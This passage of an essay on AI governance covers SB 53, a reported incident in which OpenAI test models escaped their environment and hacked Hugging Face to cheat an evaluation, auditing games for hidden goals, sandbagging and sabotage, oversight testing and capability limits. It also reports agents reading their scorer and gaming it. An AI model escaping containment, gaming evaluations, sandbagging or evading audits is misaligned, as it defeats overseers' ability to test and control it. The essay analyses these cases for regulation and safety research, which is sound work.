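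In Coglianese and Crum's scheme, a developer would document what each system is for, identify how it could fail or cause harm, and keep records open to regulators or outside auditors. The law could also require adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave during training. They would keep exact rules for well-understood risks. For instance, the law might require a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks it how to harm themselves.

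This gives a general measure a good deal of operational content. An inspector can check whether a plan exists, whether it is up to date and whether people follow it. It is harder to judge whether the plan is any good, because a company could fill a long document with dangers it already controls.

There is some evidence that such laws reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite research in which toxic air pollution fell in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and other research in which foodborne illness fell after planning became compulsory for food producers. They caution that good results are never guaranteed. Most AI safety measures lack this kind of evidence. But pollution and food poisoning were familiar dangers long before the laws existed, so the studies are much stronger evidence that compulsory planning helps companies control known hazards than that it helps them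 find new ones.

Coglianese and Crum discuss a 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark street in Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was, and the human overseer was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is possible, but the reviewer would first have had to think of darkness as a danger.

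They also see a management-based approach in Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. The article starts from foreseeable risks, a limit much like "recognized", but it also requires providers to look for new risks after the system is on the market.

### California's SB 53 in its first year

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, leaves most of the detail to the companies it regulates. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis from the California Assembly (2025), the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. The state can then hold a company to what it wrote,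 since SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about complying with the framework, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. According to another Assembly analysis, lawmakers exempted statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this in terms of an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*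 (2025), which preceded the law.

Several choices that will determine how much SB 53 requires are still open. Ziosi and colleagues include among them which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. The vagueness objection is about the level of detail, which the legislature has left to the people who carry out the law. Brookings describes the law's catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. Compliance will be much easier to judge where a company has made a specific commitment.

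SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in the state's view, the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

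SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, one of its more exact provisions, did not cover this danger. The Assembly's analysis shows that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the same hack was reportable in Europe under the AI Act, although future hacks may not be.

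California has since begun to settle what it expects of developers, mostly by other routes. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that by early October Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security. He sued in November, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) summarises his case as a claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes the accusation that OpenAI made agents without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect" users. That wording is as open as anything in a company's framework. If the case reaches a judgment, a court may have to decide what monitoring would have been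 adequate, which would give other developers a standard to measure themselves against.

The state is also moving towards rules. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two September laws, one creating a framework for independent bodies that assess AI systems and the other a register of auditors. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and that there is no standard a model must meet before release. Recommendations the state published on 18 November would change both. The recommendations, as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards instead of the companies, require independent testing at every stage, and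 hold the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

Both sides of the disagreement over SB 53 can find support in this history. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had argued that transparency alone was not enough. The recommendations came four months after the hack, which is quick for a government, but they bind nobody until they become law. The state also learned of the incident from the company responsible, and an open standard can gain content from experience only if the people who interpret it learn of that experience.

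### Broad principles as instructions to a model

Developers can also give open wording to the model itself. The model then has to interpret it immediately, in every conversation, with no judge to consult.

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model writes two answers to a question and another model chooses the one that better fits a written principle. A preference model learns from many such choices to score answers, and the developer trains the final chatbot to score highly. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how specific the principles need to be. One set of principles targeted five traits in a chatbot: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having its own identity. The other set expressed one idea, doing what is best for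 humanity, in nine wordings. In their cleanest comparison, they trained a preference model for each set on the same questions and pairs of answers, so only the principles differed.

On nine tests closely related to the five traits, the specific principles did somewhat better. The broad principle came close on several tests but was weak on identity, where the preference model using it picked the harmless answer a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The broad principle also worked well only in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. The next largest, with 52 billion, did much worse.

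The results were different for harms outside the list. Kundu and colleagues used 500 pairs of answers for which four people had agreed on the less harmful one. These pairs covered ordinary harms, such as toxic or illegal advice, that neither set of principles targeted. The broad principle beat the specific ones on these pairs. With a more varied set of training questions, it even beat a preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that an instruction too vague for an inspector can still teach a model something that carries over to cases nobody wrote down.

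The experiment is now three years old, and its tests measured what models wrote or which answers they preferred, not what they did as agents. It also relied on more assumptions about danger than the principle suggests, because Kundu and colleagues got the varied questions by starting from their five traits and having a model invent more. A chatbot that they trained on the broad principle without any human data on helpfulness became evasive, and so less useful, after about 250 training steps. When they added that data, the chatbot was about as helpful as one trained on a conventional longer constitution, nearly as harmless, and much less inclined to express a desire for power.

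Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a model fills in "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to notice before release. This is a form of the hidden-assumption objection, except that the assumptions are in the training data rather than the principle. Judges also fill in open wording, but they usually publish their reasons, and a higher court can overrule them.

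Developers have since moved further towards broad principles with explanations. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a constitution that explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, but it also kept firm boundaries. Both documents combine rules for some cases with standards for the rest, as many legal systems do. They show what the developers expect to work, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

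### When the first case is a catastrophe

Courts and inspectors learn what open wording means from repeated cases. OSHA can work out what the general duty clause requires of a bakery after a dust explosion because other bakeries survive and have a reason to change. If the first failure of an AI system kills millions of people, an explanation of what the developer should have done comes too late to protect them.

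The earlier figures left out this harm. Suppose that in the first case a company misjudges what a standard requires, and the mistake costs 1,000. Ten uses of the standard then cost 1,060 in total, while a rule that would have prevented the mistake costs 110. If the harm is large enough, the rule is better even for a danger that arises only once.

However, the rule costs 110 only if somebody knows what to write in it. If nobody has foreseen a danger, the usual alternative to a standard is no law at all. The critics' point is therefore a strong reason to write rules for catastrophes people can already describe, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but a much weaker reason to abandon standards for the rest.

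A standard can also gain content from failures that do little damage, if serious failures tend to follow smaller ones of the same kind. The hack of Hugging Face was one such failure, and it prompted an investigation, a lawsuit and proposed rules. It therefore matters that lawmakers limited parts of SB 53's reporting requirements to incidents that cause harm. OSHA treats a near-miss report as evidence that an employer knew of a hazard, whereas SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report an escape by its own models. Some catastrophes may come without a smaller failure first, for example if an attacker keeps a method secret until using it, and experience won't help with those however good the reporting is.

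Lawmakers can reduce the problem by settling some parts of a measure in advance and leaving others open. Under California's proposed shutdown power, companies would have to develop verified procedures beforehand for shutting down their models, and the state would have the authority to order a shutdown. Only the meaning of "emergency" would be decided as events occurred. An official could then use the power against a danger that no court has ever considered, provided that someone discovered it in time.

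## Whether a general safeguard can be tested before the danger is known

A regulator that can order a shutdown would like to know beforehand how likely anyone is to discover a new danger in time. Critics who raise the hidden-assumption objection doubt that anyone can measure how a safeguard performs against dangers nobody has described. Defenders reply that the danger needs to be unknown only to the people who design or run the safeguard, and that someone else can know all about it.

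They propose a held-out test. One group picks a fault or a type of attack, keeps it secret from the safeguard's designers or operators, and counts how often the safeguard catches it. Suppose a detector flags 10% of everything a system does but 40% of the hidden faults. A flagged behaviour is six times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one, at least for faults like those the testers hid. This is the ratio r from the counting argument, which a company would otherwise have to guess.

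### Image classifiers and unfamiliar attacks

An attacker can make an image classifier mistake a dog for something else by altering the picture. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier as it learns and teach it the right answers. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested how far training against one kind of attack protects against others. Developers usually trained against small changes to pixels, limiting either the change to any one pixel or the total change across the picture. Kang and colleagues held out six other attacks. One limited the total change differently, and the rest warped the picture, altered its compressed form, or covered parts of it with artificial fog, snow or patterned noise.

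They scored the classifiers on a scale where 100 means a classifier withstands an attack as well as the best classifiers trained on it. An undefended classifier averaged 14 on the six held-out attacks. Training against pixel changes of limited total size raised the average to 51, though it did little against fog and cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 87% to 77%. The best score on each attack was above 80. So training on one attack gave protection against others, but much less than training on those attacks directly.

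More training of the same kind could weaken protection against other attacks. When the developers quadrupled the permitted change to each pixel, the score on that attack rose from 72 to 89, but the average on the held-out attacks fell from 42 to 38. Anyone who tested only the familiar attack would have seen only improvement. Training against both standard attacks at once took twice the computing power and added 0.2 points to the best average. A method called AugMix uses no attacks and instead mixes random alterations into the training pictures. It gave another classifier a small gain, raising its average from 13 to 23 with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

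*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used 18 of the 20 attacks in a later version of the benchmark to test a defence meant for failures that developers have not identified. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the signals inside the network instead of the input. These signals represent concepts more compactly than raw pixels or words do, so it may be easier to set off a hidden fault by disturbing them than to find the input that triggers it. Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and trained the defence without using those triggers.

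With image classifiers, the new method beat ordinary adversarial training on every measure. Its gain in a combined score for ordinary accuracy and resistance to the held-out attacks was 68% larger. The advantage was also 68% for trojans set off by a patch on the picture, but only 1.5% for those set off by natural features. With a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. With a language model, which method was better at removing eight trojans depended on which of two datasets the researchers used. Some settings made the trojans harder to remove. Ordinary adversarial training also made most of the image classifiers more vulnerable to the held-out attacks.

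These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The largest model Casper and colleagues used had 7 billion parameters, and they did not test attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety training. They also chose which layer of the network to disturb partly by how robust the result was, so the held-out attacks may have influenced the design. Researchers later developed a targeted version which, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), directs the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours. Somebody has to name those behaviours first, so the newer method lacks some of the generality that made the original interesting.

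### Searching a model for a planted fault

With language models, the usual held-out test is an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported one in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal that goal. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Their methods included behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's internal workings, and searches of its training data.

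*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. An outside auditor who cannot see a company's training data is in the same position as that team.

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Other researchers changed what the auditors had to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) hid two models that deliberately underperformed on ability tests among three that did not. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman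 and colleagues (2026) tried a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess.

| Experiment | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the secret goal from March 2025 | One AI agent | Found in 13% of attempts |
| The same goal | Many agents pooling their findings | Found in 42% of attempts |
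| Anthropic, ten planted behaviours | An agent, with a person reading its transcripts | 7 of 10 found |
| Taylor and colleagues, two underperforming models among five | A team with 160 hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| The same five models | The team with 80 more hours, now allowed to train the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues, three saboteurs among five | An agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |
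| The same five models | The agent and a researcher, in two hours | All 5 classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | An agent that could only chat | Found in 35.5% of attempts |
| The same 56 models | The agent with the best extra tool | Found in 58.0% of attempts |

The results probably vary so widely partly because the testers put different amounts of effort into hiding the fault. Taylor and colleagues had a team whose job was to defeat the auditors. The sabotaging models in the Anthropic test had no training in evading an audit, and one model's reasoning included a statement that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. Both games also used very few models. Tossing a coin for each model would classify all five correctly one time in 32, and would do as badly as the 160-hour team about one time in five.

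The sabotage test does measure what a human reviewer adds. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its averages and summary obscured the incriminating ones for two of the three saboteurs. A researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Taylor's team raised false alarms about all three innocent models in the first phase. The opposing team had given models harmless oddities, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. AuditBench contains no innocent models and lets the agent make ten guesses, so its 58% figure doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse an innocent model.

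The AuditBench results also depended on how the researchers planted each behaviour. The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in models trained on documents describing them than in models trained on example conversations. Averaged across the tools, the success rate ranged from 51% for the easiest training method to 22% for the hardest. With the hardest method, no tool improved on plain chatting by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which method best resembles how faults arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves traces that make planted faults easier to find than real ones. But their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, so current agents may do better.

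Although detection did not work, Taylor and colleagues found that every underperforming model regained its full performance after training on a single correct answer from the test in question. A company could do this to every model it evaluates without deciding which ones to suspect. But training on other tests was ineffective, so the company would still need to know which ability a model might be hiding.

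Trainers had given each of these models its disposition. A model that worked out for itself how to behave during an audit might be harder to catch. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that a misaligned model could pass all of Anthropic's evaluations if it found fairly simple strategies during training, and takes a later test with a purpose-built model as confirmation. This is a commentator's judgement, not a detection rate, but it points to a real gap in the games described above.

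### How much the auditor still has to guess

Where an audit for unspecified faults begins affects what it finds. To broaden the search, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds test conversations based on 106 prepared instructions, many of which concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage. In 41 of 64 attempts with the summaries, the agent recognised a model that gives in to mistaken users, compared with 17 without them. But its recognition of a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 attempts to 37. With the summaries, the agent questioned the models less and spent much of its effort on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

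*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to detect a hidden behaviour without guessing what triggers it. The method trains a model on open examples of a bad behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of the model's adjustable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form learns it with less training than one that doesn't. The first experiment used five pairs of models, with one model in each pair built to misbehave only when told that nobody would review its answers. The method distinguished the two models in all five pairs without any mention of the missing review, while ten established techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour failed to distinguish them.

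It also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Earlier researchers had run a large automated search that found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6 pretend to have run computer code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the adjustable numbers change, the model reached 64% of the full training effect for the pretence and 0% for the other two behaviours.

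The auditor no longer has to know when the behaviour appears, but still has to specify what it is, though perhaps only approximately. For seven AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues used examples of related behaviour rather than the hidden behaviour itself. To expose a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, they used calls for hasty deployment. However, they had picked models that showed the hidden behaviour clearly, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

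The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that naming a dangerous behaviour is harder than testing for it. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) divided the incident into four kinds of misbehaviour: leaving files on shared systems without permission, asking other agents for help, passing on security weaknesses, and using those weaknesses to get outside. They report that standard tests did not measure most of these, and that safety researchers had not marked them as especially worrying. But when they gave an auditing agent a general description of each, it got GLM 5.2, a publicly available model, to show all four.

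The number of attempts needed varied greatly among the four behaviours. Asking other agents for help was by far the rarest and accounted for most of the computing used. Letting a second agent review earlier failures and suggest new ideas cut the computing needed to find this behaviour by a factor of 2.2. More computing power can therefore widen a search if someone has described what to look for. Here the descriptions came from people who already knew what had happened. The experiment is good evidence that the tests could have caught these behaviours, and also that nobody had thought to test for them.

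### Testing the people who oversee

Human oversight can be tested in the same way. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking it under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. In the first, an auditor goes through a checklist, such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and warned about trusting the machine too much. In the second, an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions they should.

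A checklist takes little effort to apply, but an oversight arrangement that protects nobody can pass it. Empirical tests need specialists in human behaviour, and a result from a hospital may not hold in a bank. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since every software update or change of staff could alter the result. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, which is the same problem the vagueness objection raises. They add that testing is limited because fairness has several definitions that cannot all be met at once, so researchers may not agree on which outputs the overseer should have caught.

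When there is agreement, signal detection theory gives a way to score the overseer. Langer, Baum and Nadine Schlicker applied it to AI oversight in a 2024 article, *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory separates how well people distinguish faulty cases from sound ones, called sensitivity, from how readily they raise an alarm. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

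The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the overseer flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An overseer who flags 80% of faulty cases and 10% of sound cases has a sensitivity of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. An overseer who flags cases at random has a sensitivity of 0.

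To be useful, the bank's promise to catch 90% of planted errors must also limit false alarms. Otherwise this overseer could meet it by raising more alarms, without getting any better at spotting errors. At the same sensitivity, a 90% hit rate comes with a 20% false-alarm rate, and an overseer who flagged every application would catch 100% of the planted errors.

The rarity of errors also matters. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are faulty. If an overseer catches 80 of the 100 faulty cases but also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, only about 7% of the alarms are real. If the same overseer raised alarms more sparingly and flagged just 1% of sound cases, about 30% of the alarms would be real, but the overseer would catch only about 42 of the faulty cases. In a test where half the cases are faulty, 89% of the alarms would be real at the overseer's original error rates. Inspectors who plant many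 errors to save time can make the job look much easier than it is.

Detecting bad outputs is only part of oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, proposes also measuring whether overseers override those outputs, follow the agreed procedure and produce good results over the long term. It recommends repeating the evaluation, because oversight improves only through successive corrections. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives another reason to repeat it. Overseers keep the necessary skill by doing the work, which the AI system now does instead, so without practice a score from the first month would say little about their skill in the third year. The article calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override the system, and for overseers to practise without it, as pilots practise flying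 without the autopilot.

### Faults that nobody thought to plant

Critics have a strong objection to all of these tests. Every planted fault comes from somebody's imagination, so a good result shows that the safeguard catches unfamiliar examples of familiar kinds. A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of real failures that resemble the planted ones, c the rate at which the safeguard catches planted faults, and u the rate at which it catches everything else. Its true catch rate is

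s × c + (1 − s) × u

A held-out test measures c. If c is 90% and u is 20%, the true rate is 76% when s is 80%, but 41% when s is 30%. More tests of the same kind improve the estimate of c but provide no information about s or u. The study of the Hugging Face hack gives some reason to fear that s is low, at least for groups of agents working over long periods.

The best reply is that testers can learn something about u by making faults less and less familiar. If the catch rate declines gradually as faults grow stranger, there is some reason to expect protection a little beyond the strangest one tested. A sudden drop would be a warning. The image experiments already show a decline of this sort, from almost 90 on the attack used in training to an average of about 50 on the others, with little gain against fog. There is also evidence from faults that nobody planted, such as the pretence of running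 code and Claude 4's tendency, noticed by Anthropic's agents, to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss". These finds show that u is above zero, but not how large it is, because nobody has counted the faults that auditors missed.

Two teams searching a model separately could roughly estimate how many faults it has, by a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the faults the first team found. If it has also found half of all the faults, there are about 30, of which the teams have missed 5. If only 3 faults were on both lists, the estimate would be 100, with 68 missed. The method assumes the searches are independent. Teams with the same training and tools will share blind spots, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too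 low. Recruiting the second team from a different profession would help.

Other improvements follow from what went wrong in the experiments. The people who plant faults should be independent of the people who built the safeguard. They should include innocent models and sound cases, keep faults about as rare as they are in practice, and report false alarms as well as catches. They should also use new faults in each test. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, which may have inflated the results. Testers have to keep the test secret from the model. Some agents in the Hugging Face study broke into the testing system, read how it scored them and changed their behaviour to match, so the researchers had to discard those runs.

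The most convincing test would not let the testers choose the faults. A company could freeze a copy of its safeguard on 1 January, collect the new kinds of failure discovered anywhere that year, and then run the old copy against them. The test would not be limited to failures the testers could imagine, though it would still miss any that no one noticed, and the results would arrive a year late. The main difficulty is that one company may not see enough new kinds of failure. Microsoft added seven categories to its list in a year. If a frozen safeguard caught five out of seven, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Companies could pool their failures, but they would have to share near misses as well as disasters. If ten companies pooled 70 new kinds and the safeguard caught 50, the range would narrow to roughly 60% to 80%.

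## Whether limits on capability can replace a list of dangers

A detector has to recognise a new danger, and nobody can say beforehand how often it will. Limits on the computing power, capability or pace of AI systems might avoid this difficulty. If a catastrophe would require a more capable model than any that exists, a ban on building such a model prevents it, even if nobody has imagined the catastrophe. Limits also seem to avoid the objection about vagueness, because a limit can be a number, which makes a breach easy to define.

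### Computing power as a first filter

Lawmakers began with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models it is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", but about a third of the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million.

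A company may exceed either figure, but above the European threshold, for example, it must assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended this use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute tends to rise with capability, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a high threshold spares small companies and most academics. But they call compute a crude proxy for risk, and recommend it as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely, not as the basis for deciding what precautions a model needs.

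The formula for a selective detector shows why a filter is not enough alone. Suppose 2% of models exceed the threshold, and each of these is 50 times as likely to cause severe harm as a model below it. Examining only these models is very efficient, because they include about half of the models that will cause severe harm, but the other half go unexamined.

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or so earlier. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which in 2024 overtook Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion. The smaller model took an estimated fifth of the training compute. The models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year.

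In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord identified another gap. Developers had begun to improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing. Two companies could run the same model, one using a thousand times as much computing on every answer, and the law would treat them alike. Ord added that developers could use this extra computing within training, by having a model compute for longer on problems and then training its successor on the answers. A threshold would count that computing only if the law defined it as part of training.

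Regulators have since answered part of this criticism. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 count the computing used to fine-tune a model and generate synthetic training data. They also make a company responsible for another company's model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify that model. SB 53, which became law that September, counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Neither the guidelines nor SB 53 counts the computing a model uses to answer customers.

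Lawmakers have not relied on compute alone to cover every danger either, and have adjusted general measures to fit particular routes to harm they had in mind. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The AI Act lets the Commission apply the rules for models above its compute threshold to a model below it for other reasons, including how many users the model has.

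### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting capability more directly. Their *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company should pass each one only after showing that it has enough safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). As a shared measure, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before.

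Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a test text and gives a probability to each token before seeing it. If there are N tokens and the model gives the i-th one the probability pᵢ, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. On average, the model predicts each token as well as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a capability limit would forbid scores below some value. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

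Limiting pre-training perplexity has advantages as a safety measure. Perplexity is an exact figure, can be defined without naming any danger, and is available before anyone releases the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared test text for all the leading companies.

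The rule for raising the limit is much less exact. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Pachocki would hold developers to each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". Neither proposal specifies the milestone. Constantin points out that the statement also leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. The vagueness objection still applies to the rule for raising the limit, because an auditor could establish that a model had exceeded the limit but not yet whether the company had met the conditions for exceeding it.

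### What perplexity leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. According to Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, the other two drawbacks are that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

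The summary includes figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a general index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit forbidding losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would have stopped very little over those years.

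Pachocki himself listed progress outside pretraining as a challenge for the proposal. Larsen and colleagues think current pretraining may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably help build even more capable ones without breaking the limit.

Manipulation could be easy because a few very bad guesses can greatly raise a model's perplexity. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, even if the model were extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a milder version. If a model gives a token a probability of one in a million instead of one in four, its log-perplexity on that token rises by about 12.4. Doing this to one token in a thousand would raise the average by 0.0124. Larsen and colleagues expect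 that auditors would catch the worst cases by reading the training programs and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure what should count as cheating. A company might have a good technical reason to change its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, even though the change alters the score.

Kaplan's point about incentives is the most serious, because it means the limit could increase some dangers. A company barred from improving pretraining has more reason to use its computing power on reinforcement learning, which rewards results and so can encourage reward hacking. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds Anthropic's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused discoveries an overhang. When the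 limit is lifted, or a company breaks it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. Rivals could also steal the discoveries in the meantime.

Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal. They argue that an incomplete limit still delays progress and that a first standard gives people something to amend. They thereby answer the objection that the limit is useless, but not the objection that it moves effort to a riskier kind of training. On that second objection, they judge only that the benefits most likely outweigh such side effects.

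### A sudden fall in OpenAI's figures

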